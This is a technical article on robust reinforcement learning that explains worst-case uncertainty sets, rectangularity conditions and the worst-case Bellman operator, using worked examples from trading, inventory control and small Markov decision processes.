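# Robust reinforcement learning when deployment differs from training: worst-case uncertainty sets and their limits

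## How deployment differs from training, and the worst-case objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. The agent usually trains in a simulator or on past records, which is cheaper and safer, before being deployed on a real robot, in a real warehouse or in a live market. The deployment environment never quite matches the training environment, and a policy with excellent training results can do badly in deployment. Robust reinforcement learning methods prepare for this difference. In the classical version, the designer specifies a set of environments that the agent might plausibly encounter, then looks for the policy whose worst result over that set is as good as possible.

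### The objective on a small example

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The table of all these probabilities is the transition kernel, $P(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities by themselves, whatever happened earlier. A policy $\pi$ is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state, possibly at random. Later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a policy under a given kernel is its expected discounted reward,

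$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\bigr],$$

where $r_t=r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ and arriving in state $s_{t+1}$. The expectation averages over the policy's random choices and the kernel's random transitions.

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, uses a three-state example that is small enough to work by hand. The agent begins in a start state and has two actions. The first leads to a good state with probability $p$ and to a bad state otherwise; the second swaps the two probabilities. The good state pays 1, the bad state pays nothing, and both lead straight back to the start. If the agent chooses the first action with probability $x$ on every round, its value is

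$$R(\pi,P)=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,\bigl[xp+(1-x)(1-p)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the chance of reaching the good state in any one round, and the fraction is the sum of the discounted rewards at steps 1, 3, 5 and so on. With $\gamma=0.9$, the fraction is about 4.74.

Suppose the training environment, whose kernel is the nominal kernel, has $p=0.7$. Always taking the first action is then worth 3.32, always taking the second 1.42, and tossing a fair coin 2.37, so ordinary training selects the first action. If $p$ is 0.4 in deployment, always taking the first action is worth only 1.89. Tossing the coin is still worth 2.37, because it reaches the good state half the time for any $p$.

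To express such departures, write the deployed kernel as the nominal kernel plus a perturbation $u$. Under the first action the nominal probabilities of start, good and bad state are $(0,\,0.7,\,0.3)$, and the perturbation $(0,\,-0.3,\,+0.3)$ turns them into $(0,\,0.4,\,0.6)$. The entries of $u$ sum to zero because the probabilities must still sum to one. The uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ collects all the kernels that the policy has to withstand, and the robust objective is

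$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;R(\pi,P).$$

The inner minimum is commonly interpreted as the choice of an imagined adversary who sees the policy and picks the kernel in the set that gives it the lowest return. That return is the policy's robust value, and computing it for a fixed policy is called robust policy evaluation.

If the set in the example contains every $p$ within 0.3 of the nominal value, so from 0.4 to 1, always taking the first action has a robust value of 1.89 and the coin has one of 2.37. No policy can guarantee more than the coin, because the adversary can always choose $p=0.5$, which makes the two actions identical. But if $p$ really is 0.7 in deployment, the coin earns 0.95 less than the attainable 3.32, a loss of 29 per cent. The coin is then a conservative policy, meaning that it gives up reward to guard against environments that will not occur. The robust policy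 depends on the radius, the permitted distance from the nominal value. At a radius of 0.1, the worst $p$ is 0.6, the first action guarantees 2.84, and the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. Above a radius of 0.2, the robust policy is the coin.

The order of moves also matters. In the basic formulation, the adversary picks one kernel before the process starts and keeps it, while the agent may react to what has happened so far. Grand-Clément shows how much reacting can help, using a set of just two kernels, $p=0$ and $p=1$. The best policy without memory is still to toss a coin, which has a value of 2.37. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, observe the next state, and from then on take whichever action leads to the good state. This policy has a value of 4.29 under either kernel. Because the kernel is fixed, the agent can learn about it, and much of the theory concerns the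 conditions under which such memory gives no advantage.

Ranking decisions by their worst outcome is much older than reinforcement learning. The statistician Abraham Wald developed it as the maximin rule between 1939 and 1950. Ou and Bi (2024), in their review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, trace its use in MDPs to Satia and Lave in 1973. Most of the early models bounded the transition probabilities by linear constraints, which made them slow to solve and often led to very cautious policies. The modern form dates from 2005, when Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui extended the standard algorithm for MDPs to the worst case, provided that the uncertainty in each state is independent of the uncertainty in the others. Bagnell and colleagues in 2001 and Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem in 2013 proved that the problem is NP-hard without that condition, so nobody expects an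 efficient algorithm for all cases.

### Four causes of mismatch

The objective takes the uncertainty set as given, but where the set should come from depends on why deployment differs from training. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library and benchmark, sorts shifts by where they enter: the agent's observations, its actions, the dynamics, the rewards, the timing of the control loop, or the meaning of visual cues. This is a sensible way to organise tests, but the cause of a shift is more useful for choosing a remedy. Four causes are worth distinguishing.

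The mildest kind of mismatch is error in estimating the kernel, which arises because training data are finite and the observed frequencies differ from the true probabilities by chance. If the value $p=0.7$ above came from 30 recorded tries, of which 21 reached the good state, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.54 to 0.86. With 2,100 successes in 3,000 tries, it runs from 0.68 to 0.72. Grand-Clément builds the uncertainty set from such intervals, with a separate radius for each transition according to how often it occurs in the data. Optimisation makes the error worse because the agent prefers actions with high estimates, which are disproportionately overestimates, so the decision-maker should expect results to fall short of the estimates on average. Ou and Bi, following Smith and Winkler, call this the optimizer's curse and point out that in a sequential problem the error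 does damage in every period. Still, this kind of mismatch shrinks as data accumulate, and the radius can be calculated statistically.

The environment can also change for reasons the agent did not cause, as when a robot's joints wear, customers' tastes shift, or a central bank raises interest rates. More records from the old environment only give a more exact picture of conditions that no longer exist. Recent data helps, as does knowing how far the outside quantity can move. The builder also benefits from the agent not having caused the change. In inventory management, an example from Ou and Bi, demand often does not depend on how much stock the firm holds, so replaying past demand is a fair test of a new ordering policy. A past slump would have run the same course whatever the agent had ordered.

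That argument fails if the environment responds to a single action. A large purchase raises the buyer's price, and a heavy load changes how a vehicle brakes. Even if the kernel is stable, so that the same action always gets the same response, that response may be missing from the training data because nobody took the action there.

Finally, the environment can respond to the policy as a whole. For example, a fund might buy 1,000 shares every morning at ten. Each order pushes up the price by itself, but after some weeks other traders also expect the order and raise their prices at one minute to ten. No single table of next-state probabilities describes this market, because the same order in the same state gets different prices depending on the fund's usual behavior. Such policy-dependent environments fit poorly with the robust objective, which keeps the uncertainty set fixed while the policy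 varies.

### An order that moves the price

Financial trading is a clear example of an action that changes the world, because exchanges record how the change happens, share by share. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell with their prices and sizes. A trader who wants to buy at once takes the cheapest offers first, then moves to higher prices until the order is filled. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) shows a snapshot of the offers to sell Amazon shares on 21 June 2012.

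| Price (dollars) | Shares on offer | Bought by an order for 100 | Bought by an order for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 223.95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 223.99 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 224.00 | 220 | 0 | 220 |
| 224.25 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 224.40 | 547 | 0 | 480 |
| Average price paid | | 223.95 | 224.21 |

The larger order costs 26 cents more per share, or 261 dollars in all. It also raises the cheapest remaining offer by 45 cents, to 224.40, until somebody posts a better one. This change in price caused by the trader's own orders is called market impact. Although it is small relative to the share price, it is large relative to the profits that short-term traders seek. If the trader resells at 224.15, the trade makes 20 cents a share on 100 shares but loses 6 cents a share on 1,000.

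A replay of historical prices shows none of this. The program looks up the price at that moment, 223.95, and charges it for any quantity. The next price in the file then follows, as it did on the day. In the training environment of Ma and Huang the recorded next state follows with probability 1 whatever the agent does, and this is the usual arrangement. For the market's part of the state it means that

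$$P_0(s' \mid s, \text{buy } 1{,}000) = P_0(s' \mid s, \text{do nothing}).$$

A trader who wants to know the impact needs the difference between these two distributions, which is zero by construction in a replay. Ten more years of records would improve the estimate of how prices move on their own, but the difference would still be zero. The gap between training and deployment comes from how the environment produces the next state, so neither more data fed through the same environment nor a better learning algorithm can close it. The resulting policy may be worse than uninformed. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) warns that an agent can learn to exploit price patterns that would disappear if the market reacted to it.

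Historical records contain other people's large orders, and analysts fit models of market impact to them. One common model, the square-root law, estimates the impact from the bid-ask spread, the daily volatility and the size of the trade relative to the day's volume. It ignores how quickly the trader places the orders. The replay doesn't include market impact unless someone adds such a model. Even a live experiment can't establish an order's impact with certainty, because no one can observe how prices would have moved without the order.

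A finer kind of replay feeds every recorded order, rather than just the prices, through a program that matches buyers with sellers. The agent's purchase then uses up orders in the book, and the 26 cents appear, but the other traders still don't react. Balch and colleagues ran 100 simulations of this kind in which an added buyer took twice the quantity available at the best price. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders kept arriving exactly as they had on the day. Current research still works this way. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books* (2026) trains agents against recorded orders and acknowledges that no recorded participant changes a price or withdraws an order because of what the agents do, which amounts to assuming that the agents' impact is negligible. That assumption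 may well be good enough for small orders in a busy market, but it is a poor one for the orders whose impact one would most like to know.

### Three ways to prepare

The direct remedy is a better simulator. Balch and colleagues also built an interactive market with 100 artificial traders, who placed partly random orders around a noisy estimate of the share's value. They ran each simulation twice from the same random seed, with and without a large order, so the difference between the two price paths was that order's impact. Here the price settled at a new level instead of returning to its old path, because the artificial traders now held different numbers of shares, valued further shares differently, and faced a changed order book. Balch and colleagues consider this result closer to existing models of impact than the replay's result, but they say it is unclear how realistic such a market is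 and decline to say which method is better.

Developers can now train the simulated market on real order flow instead of writing the traders' rules by hand. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a generative model of this type in which the price falls after the experimenters inject sell orders and rises after they inject buy orders. Those directions are correct, but a trading policy's profit depends just as much on how far the price moves and for how long. The builder of a simulator needs a correct account, in advance, of how everyone else will respond. Where that account is wrong, the agent trains on another environment that differs from deployment. Ma and Huang also object that good market data are hard to obtain and that large simulations with many agents are very expensive.

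A cheaper remedy is to train over randomly varied environments, a technique often known as dynamics randomisation. In each episode the builder draws the friction of a robot's joints, say, or the weight of its load from some distribution $\mu$, and the agent learns a policy that does well on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mu}\bigl[R(\pi,P)\bigr].$$

The three-state example shows how randomised training differs from the worst-case objective. If $p$ is drawn uniformly from the range 0.4 to 1, its average is 0.7, and the best policy without memory always takes the first action, for an average value of 3.32. Under the worst-case objective, the coin is the best choice over the same range. The average is the better guide for a firm that will deploy a thousand agents in slightly different places, while someone with a single deployment and no tolerance for a bad one has reason to prefer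 the coin. An agent with memory can also do better under randomised training, because it can use its first few visits to work out which environment it is in.

Here the builder must supply a simulator with adjustable parameters, a range for each parameter, and a probability for each value in the range. The probabilities matter, but they are often guesses. Omitting a parameter is an even more serious problem. For example, in a replayed market, the agent's order does not affect the next price, however much the builder varies the volatility, spread and trading volume.

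A worst-case set requires bounds on how far the kernel can move, but no probabilities and no model of how the response comes about. The agent can keep training on the nominal environment, with each update corrected for the worst perturbation in the set. This is why Ma and Huang recommend it for traders who have historical data but no trustworthy simulator. If the deployed kernel lies in the set, the policy's expected discounted reward will be at least its robust value, a guarantee that the average cannot provide.

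The result therefore depends on whether the set contains the true kernel, and on what else it contains. Ma and Huang illustrate the second point with a hypothetical set that holds only the kernel describing the true market impact. Robust training on this set would be the same as training in the real market. Adding other kernels leaves the evaluation of a policy accurate as long as the true kernel remains the worst one for that policy. If another kernel is worse, the robust value falls below what the policy would really earn, and training starts to favour protection against a market that does not exist. They concede that no existing method, including their own, can rule this out in theory. A smaller set makes it less likely but is also more likely to exclude the true kernel.

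The remedies combine well. A rough simulator or a fitted impact model may be too unreliable to train on but still good enough for setting the bounds. For the Amazon snapshot, anyone who has seen the order book knows that an order for 1,000 shares costs about 26 cents a share extra, and can be certain that it won't lower the price.

Experiments give no reason to adopt any of these methods without testing it first. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust algorithms, including worst-case updates, dynamics randomisation and training against a learned adversary, in 273 settings with different disturbances, some of them demanding robotics tasks. The robust methods beat standard ones on average, but the performance of both groups fell markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it helped.

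### What the builder has to choose

Using a worst-case set requires choosing its structure, shape and size, then how to compute the minimum and how to test the result. These choices constrain one another.

The structure of the uncertainty set determines which uncertain quantities the adversary may set independently of each other. If the order book is thin at ten o'clock, it is probably thin a minute later, so an adversary who can choose each minute separately has powers that no real market has. But this independence, known as rectangularity, makes the calculation easy. The shape of the set determines the directions in which the kernel may move. A norm ball around the nominal kernel treats a price rise and a price fall after a large purchase as equally possible, while Ma and Huang's elliptic sets try to skew the set towards the rise. The size of the set is its radius, which determined the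 choice between the first action and the coin in the three-state example. Sampling error can suggest a radius when the mismatch comes from estimation, but even a long price history contains no comparable figure for the agent's own impact.

How to compute the worst case depends on the uncertainty set. For some sets, a formula gives the worst perturbation directly. Others need an optimisation routine at every update, and when several states share uncertainties, evaluating even one fixed policy can be intractable. Testing has to include the environment's response to the policy if training left it out. For example, testing a robust trading policy only on replayed prices from another period doesn't show how it performs when its own trades move prices.

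## Deciding which uncertainties the worst case may set independently

A transition kernel has one row of next-state probabilities for every state and action. Before deciding how far the rows may move, the builder of an uncertainty set has to decide which of them may move separately. In an sa-rectangular set, all of them may. Each state-action pair has its own set $\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ of permitted rows, and any combination of permitted rows is a permitted kernel:

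$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

An s-rectangular set is more general. The rows for different actions in the same state may depend on each other, but rows in different states may not:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_{s},$$

where each element of $\mathcal{P}_s$ gives the rows for all actions in state $s$ together. Every sa-rectangular set is therefore also s-rectangular. A general set may link any rows at all, including rows in different states.

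The term "rectangular" comes from geometry. In a rectangle, a point's horizontal position doesn't limit its vertical position, whereas a point far to the right in a disc has little room to move up or down. Grand-Clément gives an equivalent test for s-rectangularity. Any two kernels in the set can be mixed by using the first one's rows in some states and the second one's in the rest, and the set is s-rectangular if it contains every such mixture. The three-state example passes because only the start state is uncertain. It isn't sa-rectangular because the same $p$ governs both actions in that state.

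### Two stops that share a probability

A vendor offers tea to one customer at stop A and, later, coffee to another customer at stop B. A share $p$ of the town drinks only tea and the rest drinks only coffee. Stop A then pays 1 with probability $p$, and stop B pays 1 with probability $1-p$. The vendor knows only that $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Ignoring discounting, the expected total is

$$p+(1-p)=1,$$

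whatever $p$ is. The uncertainty about the town has no effect on the vendor's expected income.

A rectangular set gives each stop its own $p$. The adversary picks 0.4 at stop A and 0.6 at stop B, so each stop pays 0.4 on average and the robust value is 0.8. If another route pays 0.9 for certain, the vendor will take it and give up 0.1 a day to guard against a town that is short of tea drinkers at one stop and short of coffee drinkers at the other, though the original set contains no such town. The possible loss grows with the radius $\varepsilon$, because the independent worst case is $1-2\varepsilon$ when each $p$ can be anywhere within $\varepsilon$ of one half.

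Independence doesn't always make the worst case worse. If both stops sold tea, the total would be $2p$ and the worst case would be 0.8 under either set. The two sets differ when the shared quantity helps the policy in one state and hurts it in another. *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (Gadot, Derman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the trade-off for uncertain rewards. A set with a separate radius for each state covers the true, linked uncertainty at a smaller radius than a linked set does, but it also grows much faster as the radius increases.

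### The adversary's own decision problem

Builders accept this drawback because independence makes the worst case easy to compute. Once the agent's policy $\pi$ is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. Its action in each state $s$ is to choose rows of probabilities from $\mathcal{P}_s$. The next state follows from these rows, averaged over the agent's actions, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. A policy in this MDP chooses rows for every state, and under s-rectangularity each such policy is also a kernel in $\mathcal{P}$. Standard theory then guarantees that one kernel is worst from every starting state, provided the set is compact, which here means that it includes its boundary.

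The standard algorithm also carries over. For a fixed policy, the robust Bellman operator turns a list $v$ of estimated values, one per state, into a new list:

$$T^{\pi}v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr].$$

Suppose two lists $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $d$ in any state. For any single kernel, the expression to be minimised is an average of next-state values multiplied by $\gamma$, plus a reward that is the same for both lists. Switching from $v$ to $w$ therefore changes it by at most $\gamma d$, and the minimum over kernels can't change by more than that either. So

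$$\max_s\bigl|T^{\pi}v(s)-T^{\pi}w(s)\bigr|\le\gamma\,\max_s\bigl|v(s)-w(s)\bigr|.$$

This property, called contraction with factor $\gamma$, means that exactly one list satisfies $T^{\pi}v=v$ and that repeated updates approach it from any starting guess. With $\gamma=0.9$, 22 updates cut the error to a tenth of its starting size.

In the three-state example with $p$ between 0.4 and 1, suppose the policy always chooses the first action. The good state is worth $1+0.9\,v(\text{start})$ and the bad state $0.9\,v(\text{start})$, so the adversary picks $p=0.4$. Then $v(\text{start})=0.36+0.81\,v(\text{start})$, which gives the 1.89 found earlier. If all values start at zero, successive updates give $v(\text{start})$ as 0, 0.36, 0.36, 0.65 and so on upwards.

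The contraction argument holds for any compact set, rectangular or not, so the updates always converge, but for a linked set they may converge to the wrong value. In the vendor example, the operator takes the minimum at each stop separately and adds 0.4 for stop B to 0.4 for stop A, giving 0.8. The correct value is 1, but nothing in the computation reveals the error. For uncertain rewards with known transitions, Gadot and colleagues prove that the operator's fixed point is the robust value over the smallest s-rectangular set containing the original one. The error is at least on the safe side, because the minimum over a larger set can't be higher.

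To find a good policy rather than evaluate a given one, the update chooses the agent's action probabilities in each state to maximize the minimum. This update is also a contraction. If the uncertainty set is compact, s-rectangular and convex (it contains every weighted average of its members), the update's fixed point is the best robust value that any policy can achieve, with or without memory.

### One demand shock, several order sizes

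The difference between sa- and s-rectangular sets matters when several actions in one state face the same uncertainty. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust RL* (Li, Wang and Si, 2026) gives inventory control as the motivating case, since demand is an external shock common to every order size.

Suppose a shop begins each day with empty shelves and orders either one crate of strawberries or three. Customers want three crates on a busy day, which has probability $h$, and one crate on a quiet day. A crate costs 1 and sells for 2, unsold crates spoil, and each crate of unmet demand costs the shop 1 in goodwill. The large order earns 3 on a busy day and loses 1 on a quiet one, for an expected profit of $4h-1$. The small order earns 1 on a quiet day and loses 1 on a busy one, for an expected profit of $1-2h$. The nominal value of $h$ is 0.4,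 and the shop wants protection against an error of up to 0.2.

An sa-rectangular set lets the adversary pick a separate $h$ for each order size. It combines the large order with $h=0.2$ and the small order with $h=0.6$, and both lose 0.2 on average. Mixing them doesn't help. If the shop could close for the day at no cost, the robust policy would be to close. With one $h$ for both orders, which an s-rectangular set can express, the shop can place the large order a third of the time and guarantee

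$$\tfrac13(4h-1)+\tfrac23(1-2h)=\tfrac13$$

for every $h$.

Most s-rectangular sets in use do not link the rows this tightly. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026), in *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, study sets that give the adversary one budget per state,

$$\sum_{a}d_a\bigl(P(\cdot\mid s,a),\,P_0(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\le\kappa,$$

where $P_0$ is the nominal kernel and $d_a$ measures how far the row for action $a$ has moved. In the shop, let the distance be the change in $h$. The best guarantee then depends heavily on the budget.

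| What the adversary may do to $h$ | Best guaranteed profit | Share of large orders |
|---|---|---|
| Move it by up to 0.2 for each order size separately | −0.20 | any |
| Move it by up to 0.4 in total across the two order sizes | −0.20 | one third |
| Move it by up to 0.2 in total across the two order sizes | 0.07 | one third |
| Move it by up to 0.2, by the same amount for both order sizes | 0.33 | one third |

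Ho and colleagues say that s-rectangular sets are less conservative and typically lead to better policies, for example when the builder estimates the set from data. Whether they are less conservative depends on the size of the budget. Li and colleagues compare separate budgets of $\rho$ with a shared budget of $\rho$ times the number of actions. With a shared budget of that size, the adversary keeps all its earlier options and can also use it all on one action, so the guarantee can't improve. It improves only if the shared budget is smaller than the sum of the separate ones. Data often justify a smaller budget, because estimation errors for different actions rarely all reach their extremes together. Li and colleagues also show that learning with s-rectangular sets of several common shapes takes no more samples than learning with sa-rectangular ones.

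Even the tightest set in the table would be too loose if the shop could keep crates overnight. The stock level would then become part of the state, and the adversary could choose a low $h$ when one crate is left over and a high $h$ when two are, even though customers don't know how much stock the shop holds. Ruling this out requires a general set.

### When the best policy has to randomise

Under an sa-rectangular set, the agent never needs to randomise. The worst row for each action is the same however often the agent takes that action, so a mixture is worth the average of its actions' worst cases, which can't exceed the best of them. The operator simplifies to

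$$Tv(s)=\max_a\min_{P(\cdot\mid s,a)\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\bigr],$$

and a fixed action in each state is enough, even if the set is not convex.

With an s-rectangular set, randomising helps when the kernel that is worst for one action is favourable for another, as high demand is for the large order. Sometimes it is necessary. In a two-state example that Grand-Clément works out with $\gamma=1/2$, the only optimal stationary policy takes the first action with probability $\sqrt3-1$, about 0.73, and guarantees 0.85, while either action alone guarantees nothing. In each state, the agent needs to mix at most one more action than the number of independent directions in which that state's rows can move. A single uncertain $h$ or $p$ therefore never requires more than two actions, even in a shop with fifty order sizes.

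Randomised policies have practical drawbacks. Grand-Clément points out that it would be hard to explain to hospital staff that a random number helped select a patient's treatment. A designer who needs a deterministic policy can choose an sa-rectangular set, which makes the worst case more pessimistic, or search for the best deterministic policy under the s-rectangular set and accept a lower guarantee.

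### What the adversary knows when it chooses

The adversary might choose new rows of the kernel at every step, either before or after seeing the agent's action, instead of fixing one kernel for ever. To see how much this can matter, let $p$ in the three-state example be either 0 or 1, and let $\gamma=0.9$.

| When the adversary chooses $p$ | Best guaranteed value |
|---|---|
| Once, before the process starts | 4.29 |
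| At every step, after seeing the state but before the action | 2.37 |
| At every step, after seeing the action | 0 |

The figure of 4.29 depends on memory, because the agent learns $p$ from its first round. If $p$ can change between rounds, knowing its earlier value doesn't help, and the agent has to toss the coin every time. An adversary that sees the action can always send the agent to the bad state.

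Grand-Clément shows that, for compact sets, a changing adversary that sees the action does exactly as much damage to a stationary policy as an adversary that picks one fixed kernel from the smallest sa-rectangular set containing $\mathcal{P}$. For a changing adversary that sees only the state, the fixed kernel comes from the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal{P}$. If $\mathcal{P}$ is already sa-rectangular, both sets are $\mathcal{P}$ itself, so all the adversaries in the table are equally harmful and the agent's best policy is the same against each. This is because an sa-rectangular set already contains a kernel with the worst reply to every action in every state, and that reply is still the worst when the process returns to the same state.

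If $\mathcal{P}$ is s-rectangular and convex, a fixed adversary is equivalent to one that changes before the agent acts. Convexity removes the agent's advantage from memory. If the adversary can choose any $p$ from 0 to 1, it can choose $p=0.5$, which leaves the agent nothing to learn, so the guarantee against a fixed $p$ falls from 4.29 to 2.37.

For linked sets, a fixed adversary and one that may change its choice at each step can give different values even when the agent has no decisions to make. Another of Grand-Clément's examples has two states, and the agent earns 1 whenever the process stays in its current state. The adversary chooses the probability that the next state is the first one, and this probability must be the same from both states. With $\gamma=0.9$, a fixed adversary can't reduce the value below about 4.99 out of a possible 10. An adversary that may change its choice at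 each step reduces the value to 0 by making the process switch states every time.

These results let the builder choose the structure based on what causes the mismatch. When the concern is market impact, other traders respond to an order after they see it, which favors an sa-rectangular set. Demand on a given day doesn't depend on the shop's order, so an s-rectangular set suits it better. A robot's worn joint stays worn in every position of the arm, so letting the worst case choose separately for each state exaggerates the risk. In the vendor example, 0.8 is the correct robust value if the town's tastes can shift between the two stops, and too pessimistic if they can't.

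### How far the condition can be relaxed

Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) showed in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, for evaluating policies, essentially no weaker condition allows the vendor's kind of link and still leaves the robust Bellman operator valid. Grand-Clément's notes of November 2026 extend this to finding optimal policies, and add results about when one policy can be optimal from every start. The table lists the conditions. Every guarantee has to hold for all reward functions, all discount factors below 1 and all starting distributions. The convex hull of a set is the set together with all weighted averages of its members.

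| Guarantee | Assumed about the set | Holds exactly when |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's fixed point gives the best robust value over the convex hull | compact | the convex hull is s-rectangular |
| The fixed point of the operator restricted to deterministic choices gives the best robust value | compact | the convex hull is sa-rectangular |
| A single policy, possibly with memory, is optimal from every start | compact and convex, with at least two states and two actions | the set is s-rectangular |
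| A single deterministic policy, possibly with memory, is optimal from every start | compact, with at least two states and two actions | the convex hull is sa-rectangular |

The proof of the first row begins with a discount factor of zero and an equal chance of starting in each state. The operator then averages each state's worst case, while the true robust value is the worst case of the average. The two are equal only if a single kernel is worst in every state at once. The vendor's problem has no such kernel, since the worst case is $p=0.4$ for stop A and $p=0.6$ for stop B. If such a kernel exists for every reward function, the convex hull must be a product of separate sets for each state.

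The third row is easier to understand from a case where it fails. Consider a one-step problem with two states and a shared $p$ anywhere between 0 and 1. In the first state, one action gives a reward of $1-p$ and the other gives $-1$. In the second state, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives $2p-1$. An agent that is certain to start in the second state should choose the safe action, because the risky one could give $-1$. But if a fair coin decides the starting state, always choosing the safe action there guarantees an expected reward of only 0, because $p$ could be 1. Taking the risky action half the time in the second state guarantees 0.25 for any $p$, because its reward rises with $p$ while the reward in the first state falls. The best behaviour in the second state therefore depends on how likely the agent was to start in the first.

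These theorems require a set to work "for all reward functions," so they show only that no broader class of sets is safe to use without checking the rewards. A linked set may still cause no error in a particular problem, as when both of the vendor's stops sell tea.

If rewards depend on the current state and action but not on the next state, the operator is also valid for compact r-rectangular sets. In such a set, every row is a known weighted average of $r$ unknown distributions, called factors, and the adversary chooses each factor separately. Rows in different states move together because they share factors. The operator remains valid because no weight is negative, so the version of a factor that leads to the lowest future value is the worst one for every row. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, for the same reason, evaluating a policy over an r-rectangular set gives the same result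 as evaluating it over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. The builder therefore gains nothing by linking the rows. This exception does not cover the vendor's problem, even if a separate state records each payment so that no reward depends on the next state, because a lower $p$ still hurts at one stop and helps at the other.

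## Computing the worst case over a symmetric set

With an sa-rectangular set, the minimum in the robust Bellman operator splits into a separate problem for each state-action pair. Suppose the reward $r(s,a)$ does not depend on the next state. If every permitted row is the nominal row plus a perturbation $u$, as Ma and Huang write it, the update for a fixed policy becomes

$$T^{\pi}v(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+\gamma\min_{u\in\mathcal{U}_{sa}}u\cdot v\Bigr],$$

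where $\mathcal{U}_{sa}$ contains the perturbations allowed for that pair and $u\cdot v$ is the sum of $u(s')v(s')$ over the next states. Everything except the last term is the ordinary update. For many symmetric sets, a short formula gives the last term.

We use one example for all the sets. An asset's price falls, stays the same or rises, with nominal probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The three next states have values 8, 10 and 12, so the nominal expectation is 10.

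### Penalties for norm balls

A norm ball of radius $\beta$ contains every $u$ whose entries sum to zero and whose norm is at most $\beta$. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, the $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value.

Because the entries of $u$ sum to zero, subtracting the same number $\omega$ from every value leaves $u\cdot v$ unchanged. Hölder's inequality then limits how negative it can be:

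$$u\cdot v=u\cdot(v-\omega\mathbf{1})\ge-\|u\|_p\,\|v-\omega\mathbf{1}\|_q\ge-\beta\,\|v-\omega\mathbf{1}\|_q,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

This holds for every $\omega$, so the best bound uses the $\omega$ that makes the last norm smallest. Some perturbation in the ball attains that bound, which gives

$$\min_u u\cdot v=-\beta\,D_q(v),\qquad D_q(v)=\min_{\omega}\|v-\omega\mathbf{1}\|_q.$$

The worst case therefore lowers the expected value by the radius times a measure of how spread out the values are. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) derive this penalty in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*. An earlier version by Derman and colleagues did not require the entries of $u$ to sum to zero, so its penalty was $\beta\|v\|_q$. With an $\ell_1$ ball of radius 0.2, that penalty would make the worst expectation in the example 7.6, lower than any of the three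 values.

For the $\ell_1$ ball, $q$ is $\infty$, the best $\omega$ is halfway between the largest and smallest values, and the spread is half the range. For the $\ell_2$ ball, $q$ is 2, the best $\omega$ is the mean, and the spread is the square root of the sum of squared deviations from it. For the $\ell_\infty$ ball, $q$ is 1, the best $\omega$ is the median, and the spread is the sum of absolute deviations from it.

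| Ball of radius 0.2 | Spread of (8, 10, 12) | Worst perturbation | Resulting probabilities | Worst expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | 2 | (+0.1, 0, −0.1) | (0.35, 0.5, 0.15) | 9.6 |
| $\ell_2$ | 2.83 | (+0.141, 0, −0.141) | (0.391, 0.5, 0.109) | 9.43 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 4 | (+0.2, 0, −0.2) | (0.45, 0.5, 0.05) | 9.2 |

In each case the adversary moves probability from the rise to the fall, and only the amount differs. The $\ell_1$ radius is the easiest to interpret, because half of it is the total probability that moves. The $\ell_\infty$ radius limits each entry separately, so its penalty sums deviations over all states. The same radius therefore has a much larger effect in a large problem than in a small one.

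A contamination set works differently. With probability $1-c$ the next state follows the nominal row, and with probability $c$ the adversary picks it freely. The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, so the worst expectation is

$$(1-c)\sum_{s'}P_0(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+c\,\min_{s'}v(s').$$

With 10 per cent contamination this is $0.9\times10+0.1\times8=9.8$. The perturbation is (+0.075, −0.05, −0.025), which moves a tenth of every nominal probability to the fall. The rule printed in the appendix of Kumar and colleagues has $-\max v$ where their definition of the set gives $+\min v$. Copying the printed rule would give 7.8 in this example, which is impossible because the lowest value is 8.

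### Keeping the probabilities valid

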